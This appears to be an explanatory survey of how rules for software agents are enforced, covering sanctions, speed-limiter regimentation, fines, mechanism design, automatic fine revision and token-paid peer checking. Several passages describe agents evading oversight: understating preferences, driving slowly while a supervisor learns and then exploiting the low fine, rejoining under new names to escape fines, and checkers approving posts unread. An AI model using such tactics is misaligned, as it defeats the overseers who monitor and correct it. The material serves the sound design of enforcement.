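# Norm compliance by software agents: incentives, explanations and excuses

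## Norms, sanctions, justifications and excuses

A software agent is a program that acts with some independence, such as by placing orders, answering customers, moving money or driving a car without a person approving each step. Platforms, regulators, legislatures and other agents set rules for these programs, which the programs can break. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which many agents interact, have asked since the 1990s how to write such rules and get agents to follow them. The question has become pressing again with agents built on language models. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) start with marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for attention, then turn to a remedy from human societies, norms backed by detection and penalties.

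Suppose a roadside camera records a driverless taxi travelling at 65 km/h on a street where the limit is 50. The recording doesn't show why the taxi was speeding. The taxi might have been saving time, because shorter trips mean more fares. It might have been taking a passenger with chest pains to a hospital two kilometres ahead. Or its map might have given the limit as 70.

The speed limit is a norm, which is a rule that specifies what an agent must, may or must not do and that the agent is able to break. The taxi violates it in all three versions, because a violation is any act or omission contrary to a norm that applies, whether or not anyone intended it. A sanction is a consequence that someone attaches to a violation, or to compliance, in order to promote compliance, so rewards count as sanctions. Fast driving wears out tyres and sometimes ends in a crash, but these consequences are not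 sanctions, because nobody arranged them to make taxis slow down.

Fines are only one kind of sanction. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) draws on law, sociology and psychology to sort sanctions along six dimensions. These apply to the taxi as follows.

| Dimension | Possible values | Examples for the taxi |
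|---|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | a fine punishes; a 30-day suspension incapacitates; advice to update the map guides |
| Issuer | formal or informal | the traffic authority fines the operator; a passenger posts a bad review |
| Locus (does the party applying the sanction also receive it?) | self-directed or other-directed | a passenger lowers her own trust in the operator; the authority sends the operator a fine |
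| Mode | direct or indirect | a fine costs money at once; a bad review works through later customers |
| Polarity | positive or negative | a cheaper permit after a clean year; a fine |
| Discernibility | noticeable or unnoticeable | a penalty notice; a customer's silent loss of trust |

Nardin and colleagues also want agents to be able to choose whether and how to sanction a violation. In their running example, three neighbours pool the output of their solar panels to earn a better price, but the plan fails because one of them, Mary, ignored the manufacturer's servicing advice. The other two may demand compensation, warn others about her, suggest regular servicing, or do nothing because she has always been conscientious. Many of the systems they survey attach a fixed penalty to each violation that cannot be waived, which is a serious gap if forgiveness is ever the right response.

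### Blocking the act or answering it

The city could also do without sanctions and require a speed limiter that keeps the taxi from exceeding 50. This is regimentation, which means building the system so that the agent cannot carry out the forbidden act. Enforcement leaves the act possible and relies on detecting violations and responding to them. Prakken (2016) points out that regimentation is the conventional approach to ordinary machines. *Ideal enforcement* describes a thought experiment in which every vehicle drives itself. Makers could then program all of them not to speed, which would eliminate speeding tickets and much of the related policing.

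The difference has an exact form in the work of Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. They write a norm as

pre → [a] viol

which reads: when the condition *pre* holds, doing *a* always leads to a state that counts as a violation. For the taxi, *pre* is "the limit here is 50" and *a* is "drive faster than 50". They then draw the agent's options as a tree in which every branch is an action and every end point carries a payoff. In their starting example the forbidden branch pays 1 and the permitted branch pays 0. A rational agent, meaning one that chooses the action with the highest expected value by its own preferences and beliefs, takes the forbidden branch. Regimentation cuts that branch off the tree. Enforcement keeps the tree as it was and alters the payoffs, so that at least one lawful end point pays more than the best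 of the unlawful ones. The taxi could still speed, but it would lose by doing so.

A designer might choose a weaker tool than a hard constraint mainly because whoever writes the rule cannot foresee every case, and a hard constraint allows no exceptions. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture, with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. If the car strictly obeys the rules, it must wait until the truck leaves. If the obstacle is a broken-down car, the wait may last hours. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken recounts a real case in which Google had capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety. Californian police stopped one that, in keeping to this cap, was holding up a long queue at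 24 mph. They held that it was breaking the rule against impeding traffic.

Exceptions can be built into the constraint, for example by giving the governor a hospital setting, but only if somebody has thought of them and a machine can recognise them. French law keeps vehicles on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency", which no sensor measures. Dutch traffic law is fairly precise by legal standards, yet Prakken finds in it a general ban on causing danger that can override the specific rules. He also thinks some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit when all the cars in a queue are doing so, and concludes that rules should guide an autonomous vehicle without wholly governing it. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) goes a little further and suggests that such vehicles may need to be capable of "strategic rule breaking"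 to share roads with people, who break some rules themselves.

All of this assumes that the agent has good judgement, but agents make mistakes, which is the case for regimentation. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have repeatedly struggled with traffic law, leading to licence suspensions and fatal crashes. This is partly because legal duties change with the situation and the jurisdiction. For example, whether a left turn is lawful may depend on the signals, the road markings and the right of way. An agent that cannot reliably work out the rule is poorly placed to decide when to break it. Grossi and colleagues accept that this is why policy makers often favour regimentation, but they reply that policy makers are limited reasoners too. They say most people therefore prefer enforcement where the legal system is reliable, though they cite no survey to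 support this.

Regimentation also offers limited protection against mistakes, because the constraint can rely on the same bad information as the agent. If a governor reads the speed limit from the taxi's faulty map, which says 70, it will let the taxi run at 65. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, addresses a similar problem in buildings. He proposes an independent checker between the agents' decisions and the equipment they control, to block commands that break the rules. The checker relies on a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model of the building, and he concedes that the twin will suffer from calibration errors and drifting sensors. The checker therefore needs audits, and people need an appeal and a remedy when it wrongly blocks something.

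Whether to use a hard block depends largely on whether the rule-writer or the agent is more likely to be wrong, and on how much harm each one's errors would do. A hard block makes most sense when a single violation would do irreparable harm and the rule-writer can state the condition in terms a machine can check. For some acts there is a middle course, which Grossi and colleagues call a retarded precondition, where the system lets the act go ahead, checks the outcome, and undoes the act if the outcome is intolerable. This works for acts that can be reversed, such as a database update, but not for a collision.

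Regimentation does not abolish the norm either. A taxi with a working governor cannot break the rule, so it no longer faces a norm in the sense defined above, but its operator still does because the operator could remove the governor.

### Explanations, justifications and excuses

The camera cannot tell the three taxis apart. Doing so requires an explanation, which is any account an agent gives of why it acted as it did. "A shorter trip earns more" is an explanation, but it does not defend the act. "The passenger needed a hospital" is a justification, in which the agent claims that breaking the norm was right in the circumstances. "The map showed 70" is an excuse, in which the agent concedes that the act was wrong but denies some or all of the blame.

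People often confuse justifications with excuses. The philosophical article *The Power of Excuses* distinguishes them with two examples. In the first, a villain threatens to kill a woman's child unless she compliments his hideous sweater, and she does. Her lie is justified, so it needs no excuse. In the second, a witness gives in to police intimidation, and her false testimony convicts an innocent person. She ought not to have lied, but the pressure on her may excuse her. On this account, an excuse changes how others may respond to a wrong, but it doesn't make every response inappropriate. That seems about right for the taxi. A bad map may be grounds for dropping the fine, but the city can still insist on a better map.

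The article argues mainly against the philosopher Jay Wallace, who holds that an excuse shows the agent broke no moral obligation, because obligations govern what we choose. The taxi with the bad map chose a speed that it took to be under the limit, so on Wallace's view it would have violated nothing. The article replies that people promise and consent to acts. A parent wants the child collected from nursery, and would be suspicious of a partner who promised only to *choose* to collect the child. The definition of violation used here also depends on the act rather than the choice. This is hard to avoid for traffic rules, since a pedestrian is in the same danger whatever the taxi's map shows. The article covers only moral excuses between people, so applying its distinctions to software is a further step, and the taxi's "belief" means only the information on which its software acts. Philosophers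 also disagree about when ignorance excuses.

An explanation can also be true and still mislead. If the taxi sped up to earn more fares and happened to have a sick passenger on board, "the passenger was ill" would be accurate, but the illness did not cause the speeding. A faithful explanation gives the considerations that produced the act. The agent need not supply it. Prakken suggests that a log of the system's internal actions may be enough for a court.

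### The parts of a governance architecture

Governing agents by enforcement requires a statement of the norms, a monitor, a judge of violations, a sanctioner and a way to revise the norms. One body may do several of these jobs, or many agents may share them.

The statement of the norms has to list the rules and settle conflicts between them. Under Dutch law, temporary signs take priority over permanent ones, and the lowest maximum applies where speed rules conflict, so a taxi with only the permanent limits on its map has an incomplete statement of the norms. The monitor, which Nardin and colleagues call the Detector, compares conduct with that statement, nearly always using partial information. For example, the camera records the taxi's speed but not its passenger or its map.

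The judge, or Evaluator, considers justifications and excuses when deciding whether and how to sanction an agent. The judge may also consider the agent's record and the effects of earlier sanctions. A more elaborate design might first separate emergencies from plain disobedience and handle each differently. The sanctioner, or Executor, carries out the decision and may need powers that the judge lacks, as when a court sentences an offender and the police imprison them.

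Judges and sanctioners can fail in their duties too. Grossi and colleagues show that an enforcing agent that has to choose between punishing and rewarding needs a norm requiring it to punish violations and reward compliance, and that this norm must also be enforced. In principle, the regress continues until every norm at some level is either regimented or automatically enforced. Even a system of fines therefore depends on some regimentation, unless the enforcers' own interests happen to lead them to enforce the norms properly.

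If the city finds that most of its speeding cases on one street are hospital runs, the rule is probably at fault and needs revising. Nardin and colleagues assign revision to a Legislator, who compares the official norms with the record of what happens in practice. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, formalises the rules about changing rules, such as the rule that a government's vote counts as enacting an amendment. He also describes a program for cases where a set of rules conflicts with a higher law. It searches for the smallest changes that would make the rules comply, keeping as close as possible to what their designers intended. Ghoroghi would deliberately make some rules harder to amend than others, so that a building's tariffs are easy to change but its basic protections are not.

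### Who is breaking the rule

Whether any of this changes the taxi's driving depends on what kind of violator it is. A calculating violator knows the norm, weighs the gain against the sanction and breaks the norm when the gain is greater. The time-saving taxi is one. The taxi on its way to the hospital may be one too, if its software weighs a life against a fine, so a calculating violator can still have a justification. A high enough expected fine will deter the taxi that breaks the norm to earn more fares, but it might also deter the one going to the hospital, which would be undesirable.

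An erring violator breaks the norm because it is mistaken about the facts or the rule. It may still be perfectly rational. For example, an agent might sensibly drive at 65 because its map lists the speed limit as 70, when the actual limit is lower. A fine won't slow the agent down while it relies on that map, but can give the agent or its operator a reason to check the map before the next trip.

The third kind is an agent whose design gives it no stable response to incentives. Ghoroghi observes that sanctions "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls", and a program may value none of it. A simple speed controller, for example, has no use for money. Language-model agents are a harder case. In older multi-agent systems, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes them, programmers defined norms formally and applied them by computation, whereas language-model agents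 work with implicit, contextual norms expressed in ordinary language. If such an agent learns of a fine only by reading about it, the fine is just more text among its instructions. Nothing guarantees that a large fine will influence the agent more than a small one, or that the same fine will have the same influence tomorrow. The company that runs the taxi may still respond to the fine by rewriting the software, but in that case the incentive applies to the company rather than the agent.

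The first question is whether, when an agent is able to break a norm, there are sanctions that would lead it to comply and that a real enforcer has the resources to apply and can detect the grounds for. The second is when a judge should reduce or waive the sanction for a violation because of the agent's explanation or the belief on which it acted. The answers can conflict. For example, if a city excuses every violation caused by a taxi's bad map, taxi operators have little reason to buy good maps.

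## Setting fines that make compliance the better choice

Suppose a taxi gains 20 each time it speeds, and the city's cameras catch one speeding trip in four. Write g for the gain, p for the probability of detection and s for the fine. Speeding then earns the taxi g − p × s on average, while keeping to the limit earns it nothing extra. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average and not about the spread around it, will comply when

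p × s ≥ g

With g = 20 and p = 0.25, the fine must be at least 80, and a careful city would charge slightly more because the taxi is indifferent at exactly 80. A fine of 20 equals the gain from speeding, but the taxi pays it on only one speeding trip in four, so it still gains 15 per trip on average. The city can also change p. If the cameras catch half of all speeding trips, a fine of 40 is enough, and if they catch one in twenty, the fine must be 400.

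Now suppose the city has a hundred taxis. Sixty gain 10 from speeding, thirty gain 20 and ten gain 100. If the cameras still catch one trip in four, a fine of 40 stops the first sixty, a fine of 80 stops ninety, and a fine of 400 stops them all. Stopping the last ten therefore requires a fine five times as high. If the fine is 80, those ten keep speeding and treat it as a price. This may suit everyone concerned, and Bench-Capon's *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* gives library fines as a possible example.

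Whether a fine of 80 suits the city depends on why those ten gain so much. It lets the hospital trips through, but it also lets taxis with well-paying airport customers pay the fine and endanger pedestrians.

### Norms that change a game

The condition treats g as fixed, but what an agent gains by breaking a norm often depends on what others do. Bench-Capon's main example has two trains running in opposite directions round a circular track and sharing one narrow tunnel. An eastbound train that enters without waiting saves time if the westbound train is elsewhere, and crashes if it is inside. To set a sanction here, a designer has to work out how the agents will act together.

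Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce the outcome the designer wants. Bulling and Dastani apply it to norms in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. They start with a system that has no norms yet. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as "the car is parked" and "the driver has paid". In each state all the agents act at once, and their combined actions determine the next state. A strategy gives an agent one action for every state, whatever happened earlier, so one strategy per agent produces a single endless sequence of states, called a path.

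Each agent has preferences over paths, defined by a list of formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how events unfold, with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Each formula has a number, and a path's value is the number of the first formula on the list it satisfies. A driver's list might give 3 to parking without paying and never getting a fine, 2 to parking and never getting a fine, and 0 to everything else.

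A norm consists of two rules. A counts-as rule defines the violation, such as parking without paying, and a sanction rule sets the penalty, which is a 50 euro fine in the paper's example. The designer applies both rules to every state, so "parked, unpaid" becomes "parked, unpaid, fined 50", and then rebuilds the game from the altered states. If the driver can still park without paying, that option is now worth 0 and paying is worth 2, so the driver pays.

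The fine works, whatever its size, because the driver's list of preferences includes fines. A driver whose list included only parking would ignore even a fine of 5,000. Bulling and Dastani suggest representing agents that are insensitive to sanctions this way, by leaving the facts that sanctions change out of the agents' preferences.

Finally, the designer writes a formula describing acceptable paths for each combination of preferences the agents might have. The norms pass the test if, for every combination, every Nash equilibrium of the rebuilt game leads to an acceptable path. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Testing all of them makes sense because the designer can't choose which one the agents will settle into. However, a game with no equilibrium passes automatically. This is a real gap because multi-agent games need not have an equilibrium,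 which is the starting point of Perelli's *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). Perelli uses norms to create an equilibrium that includes the wanted behaviour, or to remove the equilibria that don't.

Bulling and Dastani's own worked example has a different oddity, which is that its sanction acts as regimentation. Two agents each show heads or tails. If they show different sides, two facts become true together. This suits both agents in one of the cases considered, but the designer wants to prevent it. The norm counts it as a violation, and the sanction deletes one of the facts. But the rebuilt game keeps a move only if it leads to one of the altered states, and no move leads to the state with that fact deleted. Showing different sides therefore becomes impossible, and the equilibria that remain are those where the agents match.

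### How hard the test is

Checking whether a given set of norms passes is Π₂ᴾ-complete, and deciding whether any suitable set exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete. These classes are at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how many layers of "there is" and "for all" they contain. Showing that a set of norms fails requires finding strategies that lead to a bad path and showing that no agent would benefit from departing from them. Finding a good set of norms adds another search to this check.

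Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can solve such problems quickly in every case. Ten agents choosing between two actions in each of 20 states have about a million strategies each, which makes about 10⁶⁰ combinations. The hardness results are for the worst case, though, and a small or simply structured system may be manageable. Bulling and Dastani (2016) again place the problems at the second and third levels in a longer treatment, *Norm-based mechanism design*, and observe that related problems are about as hard.

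Letting agents remember earlier events makes these problems harder to solve. Perelli's agents have memory, and his problem of creating a good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. When n is 6, that number exceeds 10¹⁹. His problem of removing every bad equilibrium may take even longer. A designer could reasonably hope to verify the rules of a small auction site before it opens, but not to compute the best set of norms for a city's traffic.

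The test also makes enforcement easy. It assumes that the monitor detects every violation, so p is 1 and a fine need only match the gain. It further assumes that sanctions cost nothing and can change any fact. Bulling and Dastani concede that such a powerful mechanism can steer agents in almost any direction. Later work limits the enforcer more. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023), for example, gives the designer a fixed budget for changing incentives.

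In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023), taxes can change how an agent pursues its goal but can never make it give the goal up. Each agent puts its goal ahead of its costs. Reaching the goal is worth at least 1 to the agent, however high the costs, and missing it is worth at most 0. If a taxi's goal is to arrive by noon and it can only do so by speeding, no tax will stop it from speeding.

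### Revising fines while the system runs

All these methods do their calculations in advance. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, argue that designers often can't foresee every situation, so the norms should change while the system is running. In one example, a road 10 km long has a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit takes 40. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, or apply it only in heavy traffic. The paper also suggests cutting the fine to 5 euros, so that more cars will break the limit. Changing the speed limit is surely better, since even a 5-euro fine penalises the cars that are doing what the designer wants.

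The same three researchers later built a supervisor that revises fines automatically, and tested it on simulated cars driving round a two-lane ring road. Each car has a maximum fine it will pay to break a norm. "Brave rich" cars prefer to drive fast and close to the car in front, and will pay up to 2 for each. "Brave middle-class" cars have the same preferences but will pay only up to 1. "Brave poor" and "cautious" cars will pay nothing, though brave poor cars speed when there is no fine for it. The researchers tested three populations: one with equal numbers of each type, one with 75% cautious cars, and one with 75% brave rich cars. The maximums imply the following upper limits on how many cars have a reason to break a norm.

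| Fine | Equal numbers | Mostly cautious | Mostly brave and rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Actual violations may be fewer, because a car that would like to speed may be stuck behind a slower one.

A fine of 3 makes every car comply, but full compliance may not help the traffic. A very low speed limit, for instance, might make every trip too long. The supervisor has to learn whether obeying each norm serves the city's objectives of short trips and few stationary cars. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities. The variables are the traffic conditions, whether cars obey each norm, and whether the system meets each objective. As the simulation runs, the supervisor fills in the tables from what it observes.

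When the objectives are met too rarely, the supervisor picks the conditions in which they fail most often and revises the fines for those conditions. Say the city wants success 80% of the time and currently gets 60%. According to the network, it succeeds 90% of the time when cars obey the speed limit and 40% when they break it. Each 10-point fall in violations therefore adds 5 points of success, so violations have to fall from 60% to 20%. The supervisor looks for the nearest untried fine at which at most 20% of cars would have a reason to speed. With equal numbers of each type, that is 3. The supervisor then tries the new fine, observes the results and repeats the process until it reaches the target or runs out of settings. If the network had shown more success when cars broke the limit, the supervisor would have looked for a fine that allowed more violations.

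The researchers compared six ways of choosing the revision. Doing the calculation above separately for each norm performed worst on average, because the supervisor changes several fines at once and the separately calculated revisions don't work well together. Doing it jointly for all the norms performed best on average. Simpler methods that chose only whether to aim for more or fewer violations performed nearly as well, except in the hardest cases.

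The test covered 12 experiments, one for each combination of the three populations and four pairs of norms. The speed limit was 3 or 8 metres per second, and the minimum gap between cars was 1 or 2 metres. Each norm could carry a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the supervisor set the fines separately for two conditions: 40 cars with an obstacle on the road, and 80 cars without one. The researchers started each method from all 256 possible settings. A setting succeeded if it met the objectives often enough, with a different threshold for each experiment. Between 3 and 96 of the 256 settings succeeded, depending on the experiment.

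The best method averaged 2 to 12 revisions, depending on the experiment, and the worst averaged 1 to 52. In the hardest experiment, where only three settings succeeded, the best method took about 12 revisions and the others took 20 to 52, with one run reaching 218.

In the hardest experiment 98.8% of the settings fail, and in the easiest 62.5% do. The researchers present these figures as the share of settings a random search would have tried, but a random search that never repeats itself would find one of three successful settings among 256 after about 64 tries on average, and one of 96 after fewer than three. The best method is therefore roughly five times as fast as chance in the hardest experiment and has little or no advantage in the easiest. The speedup is still useful, because on a real road every failed setting means another period of bad traffic. The experiments don't test whether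 real agents respond to fines as the model predicts, since the researchers programmed the cars to do so.

### Unknown preferences and uncollectable fines

The supervisor starts with a correct estimate of each type's maximum payment. Outside a simulation, somebody has to obtain these estimates. The researchers suggest asking agents to declare their preferences before they join, or learning those preferences from their behaviour.

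Both methods give agents a reason to mislead. A taxi that would pay 2 to speed can gain by declaring 1, because the supervisor may then set the fine at only 2, and the taxi can go on speeding. A taxi that knows the supervisor is learning from its behaviour can drive slowly until the supervisor has settled on a low fine. A declaration scheme would need to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each agent does best by telling the truth, and nothing in the supervisor's design ensures this.

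A partial reply is that the supervisor doesn't need to know agents' exact preferences. With no information about an agent, it can assume that the agent will break the norm whenever it can, then correct this assumption as it counts actual violations. The researchers propose something similar as future work. The initial guess is cruder, however, and will probably need more revisions. This approach also tends to raise fines, because the supervisor plans for everyone who might violate the norm rather than only those who will. In the example above, a fine of 2 might have brought violations below 20%, but the supervisor goes straight to 3. The supervisor also can't learn a stable pattern from agents that don't respond consistently to fines, which may include some language-model agents.

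The fine also has to be collected. If the taxi's operator has only 50 in the bank, a fine of 80 is in effect a fine of 50. At p = 0.25 it costs 12.5 on average, which is less than the gain of 20, and raising the official fine to 8,000 doesn't change that. Software makes collection harder, because an operator can often shut down an agent that owes money and start a copy under a new name.

Neither model allows for this. In Bulling and Dastani's, the fine takes effect as soon as the violation occurs. In the ring-road simulation, a car that can't afford a fine never breaks the norm, because a single maximum represents both what it is willing to pay and what it can pay. The simulated "brave poor" cars therefore comply as soon as the fine reaches 1, although a real agent with nothing to lose is the hardest to deter with fines.

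The usual remedy is to require a deposit. If every taxi must deposit 80 before it may drive, the city can always collect the fine, but small operators who can't raise the money are kept out. The city can also suspend the taxi, provided it can't return under a new name, or fine a company with more assets. Where none of these is possible, the city has to raise p. For a taxi with 50 in the bank, catching 40% of speeding trips would be enough.

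### Why the fine should not simply be enormous

If deterrence requires only that p × s, the chance of being caught times the fine, be large, the cheapest policy seems to be few cameras and a huge fine. With p at 0.01, a fine of 2,000 deters the taxi that gains 20 from a violation.

Mistakes are one reason not to set very large fines. Suppose a taxi's map gives the wrong speed limit on one trip in a hundred, and cameras catch a quarter of the resulting violations. Raising the fine from 80 to 10,000 then raises an honest operator's average cost per trip from 0.20 to 25, which might be more than it earns. Some operators would buy better maps, but others would leave the market or drive well below any plausible limit. A large fine also makes it worth spending more to avoid detection, for example by obscuring number plates.

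A maximal fine for minor violations also removes the reason to limit harm. If driving at 55 in a 50 zone already brings the largest possible fine, driving at 90 brings the same fine. Suppose the taxi gains 20 from mild speeding and 30 from dangerous speeding, cameras catch a quarter of either, and the law caps all fines at 80. If the city charges 80 for both, mild speeding earns the taxi nothing on average, but dangerous speeding earns it 10, so it speeds dangerously. Because the fine for dangerous speeding can't go any higher, the city has to cut the fine for mild speeding to less than 40 to make it the more attractive of the two.

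The rules of the ring-road simulation had the same weakness. Once a car had paid a fine for breaking a norm, such as the speed limit, it could keep breaking that norm without another fine until it completed a lap.

The standard solution is to set higher fines for worse violations. Without the cap, fines of 80 for mild speeding and 120 for dangerous speeding would deter both. Fines can also depend on what the agent has already done. Hyland and colleagues show that taxes which vary with the history of the game are strictly more powerful than taxes fixed for each action, meaning they can bring about some behaviour that fixed taxes cannot. A city could charge more for each further minute of speeding, or give a discount to a taxi that slows down and reports itself. These schemes require the monitor to record how fast the taxi went and for how long, as well as whether it broke the limit.

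Grading fines fails only when a cap or an offender's inability to pay leaves too little room between the smallest fine that deters and the largest the city can collect. Better detection lowers the fines needed to deter speeding. If cameras caught half of all speeding trips, the two fines could fall to 40 and 60, both below the cap of 80, but the cameras would cost money.

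## Paying agents to check one another

Detection costs websites money too. Suppose software agents post content on a shared site whose rules forbid copyrighted images and abusive comments. Somebody may sue the site's operator over a post, so the operator wants each one checked before publication, but doing all the checking itself may be too expensive. The operator can't count on fines to pay for the work, because an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under a new name.

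*An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) describes a similar trick used by people on the file-sharing network Kazaa. Kazaa rated users by how much they uploaded compared with how much they downloaded, and gave newcomers an average rating. Users could download freely until their rating fell, then delete their stored information and come back as newcomers.

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the agents check one another's posts and earn tokens for it. The tokens are scrip, a currency that has value only inside the system that issues it. An agent needs a token to post, so it has a reason to check. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and returning under a new name.

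### How the tokens circulate

In the model, one randomly chosen agent at a time gets the chance to post. A published post is worth 1 to that agent. Checking a post takes the checker effort α, a number between 0 and 1 (say 0.05). Each post has the same probability b of being bad, that is, of breaking the site's rules. The site discards any bad post that a checker finds, so a violation occurs only when a bad post is published.

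Posting costs one token. A checker earns 1/b tokens for finding a bad post and nothing otherwise, where b is the fraction of checks that find one. If b is 0.1, the reward is 10 tokens and one check in ten earns it, so a check earns 1 token on average, enough to pay for one post.

The site could act as a bank, collecting one token for each post and paying out 10 for each bad one, but the number of tokens in circulation would drift because the number of bad posts varies by chance. Over 100 posts the bank collects 100 tokens. If 5 of the posts are bad, it pays out only 50, and the agents have 50 fewer tokens than before. If 15 are bad, it pays out 150, and they have 50 more. These errors build up, and after 10,000 posts the total would typically be off by about 300 tokens.

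The total matters because both a shortage and a glut stop people working. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) retells the story of a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington, whose members paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, so nobody could earn any. The co-op then issued so many that most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to babysit.

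Alechina and colleagues keep the total number of tokens constant by having the agents pay each other. An agent that writes a post gives its token to a randomly chosen agent that holds fewer than the maximum. If the post turns out to be bad, a randomly chosen agent with at least 10 tokens gives 10 to the checker.

An innocent agent, chosen at random, pays for somebody else's bad post. If the author had to pay, it would need 11 tokens before it could post at all. Since every agent is equally likely to make a mistake, random payment costs each of them the same on average. The author of the bad post loses only the post and the token it paid to submit it. This is lenient on accidents, but it gives a careless agent little reason to become careful. If some agents made three times as many mistakes as others, the careful agents would be subsidising the careless ones.

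### Deciding when to check

An agent with no tokens will miss its next chance to post, so it has a strong reason to earn one. An agent with 50 tokens won't spend a fifty-first for a long time. Agents in the model value later benefits less than earlier ones, so that extra token isn't worth 0.05 of effort today. Each agent therefore does best, or very nearly so, with a threshold strategy: it volunteers to check whenever it has fewer than k tokens, and not otherwise. The site picks one volunteer at random.

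The best threshold k for one agent depends on what the others do. If the others raise their thresholds, more of them compete for each check, tokens become harder to earn, and the agent has reason to hold a larger reserve. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is a k such that, when every agent uses it, none can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy.

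Everyone using a threshold of 0 is also an equilibrium. In that case, nobody checks, every post goes up, and no agent can do better by volunteering alone. The researchers suggest that the site announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to follow it, which should work once enough of them do. The site could also threaten to shut down if nobody checks.

The site should issue as many tokens as it can without removing the need to work, so that few agents miss a chance to post. But slightly exceeding that limit can stop all work. In one service-trading system that Kash and colleagues analyzed, welfare rose until agents held an average of about 10.25 tokens, and by 10.5 nobody would work.

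### Accidental violations

The first version of the model covers inadvertent violations. The agent doesn't know that its post is bad and gains nothing extra from it, like the taxi with the wrong speed limit on its map. As long as the average holding is comfortably below k, some agent always has a reason to volunteer, so every post is checked and every bad post is discarded. Alechina and colleagues call this perfect enforcement.

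Perfect enforcement isn't always worth having. Discarding a bad post deprives its author of 1 unit of value, and each check costs 0.05 whether or not it finds a violation. With b at 0.1, checking increases the total payoff only if a published violation would do the site more than 1.5 units of harm. A defamatory comment that might lead to a lawsuit would easily do that much harm, but a price that is a day out of date might not.

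### Why deliberate violators can't all be caught

In the second version, violations are strategic. The agent knows whether its post is bad, and a bad post that gets through is worth κ, which is more than 1. For example, κ would be 2 if a copied photograph attracted twice as many customers as an original one. Checkers still earn tokens only when they find a bad post. Perfect enforcement is now impossible.

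1. Suppose checkers catch every bad post. A bad post then earns its author 0 and a good one earns 1, so no rational agent submits a bad post.
2. With no bad posts to find, checking costs 0.05 and never earns a token, so no rational agent checks.
3. With nobody checking, a bad post earns 2. Agents therefore start submitting bad posts, and nobody catches them, which contradicts the first step.

Paying for every check wouldn't help, because a checker could take the money without reading the post. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, similarly argues that even if agents still volunteered, they would report that the post was fine without looking at it.

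The solution is to tolerate a few bad posts so that checkers have something to find. After an agent submits a post, the site asks for a checker with probability 1 − 1/κ, so when κ is 2, half of all posts are checked. A bad post then earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, the same as a good post. This exactly meets the deterrence condition from the previous section, because the gain from breaking the rule is 1, the loss if caught is 2, and the chance of being caught is one half.

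The designer then chooses a tolerable share of bad submissions, β*. If β* is 1%, the reward for finding one is 1/β*, or 100 tokens, so a check again earns 1 token on average. To keep the actual share near this target, the site tracks β, the share that checkers find to be bad. If β strays too far from β*, the site changes the probability of a check to 1 − β*/(βκ). With κ at 2 and β* at 1%, this gives the following values.

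| Share of checked posts found bad | Share of posts the site checks | Average value of a bad post to its author (a good one is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.8% | 37.5% | 1.25 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 2% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.2 |

The only equilibrium is for 1% of submissions to break the rules. If more do, the site checks more and bad posts stop being worthwhile, and if fewer do, it checks less and they become worthwhile again. Half of the bad submissions escape a check, so about one published post in 200 breaks the rules.

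The target can be any number above zero, but a small one is hard to implement. For a target of 0.1%, the reward is 1,000 tokens, and some agent must have that many to pay it. In a system with 1,000 agents and 2,000 tokens, a single reward would be half of all the tokens. A very low target therefore requires very many agents, or agents patient enough to hold large reserves.

A more basic weakness is that, at the target, each agent is indifferent between good and bad posts. It earns 1 on average from either, so it has no incentive to comply or to choose a bad post exactly 1% of the time. The adjustments in the table have to keep the rate at 1%, and they respond to the behaviour of the whole population, which one agent among thousands barely affects.

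The adjustments give some protection against mistakes in setting up the system. If the designer believes κ is 2 but it is really 3, checking half of all posts isn't enough to deter anyone. Bad submissions rise and the site checks more, until the rates settle with two thirds of posts checked and 1.5% of submissions bad, which misses the site's target but not disastrously.

### Agents that work together

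A group of agents may still gain by departing from an equilibrium together. Alechina and colleagues call a mechanism m-resilient if no group of up to m agents can gain in this way, and they argue that theirs is m-resilient for groups of reasonable size.

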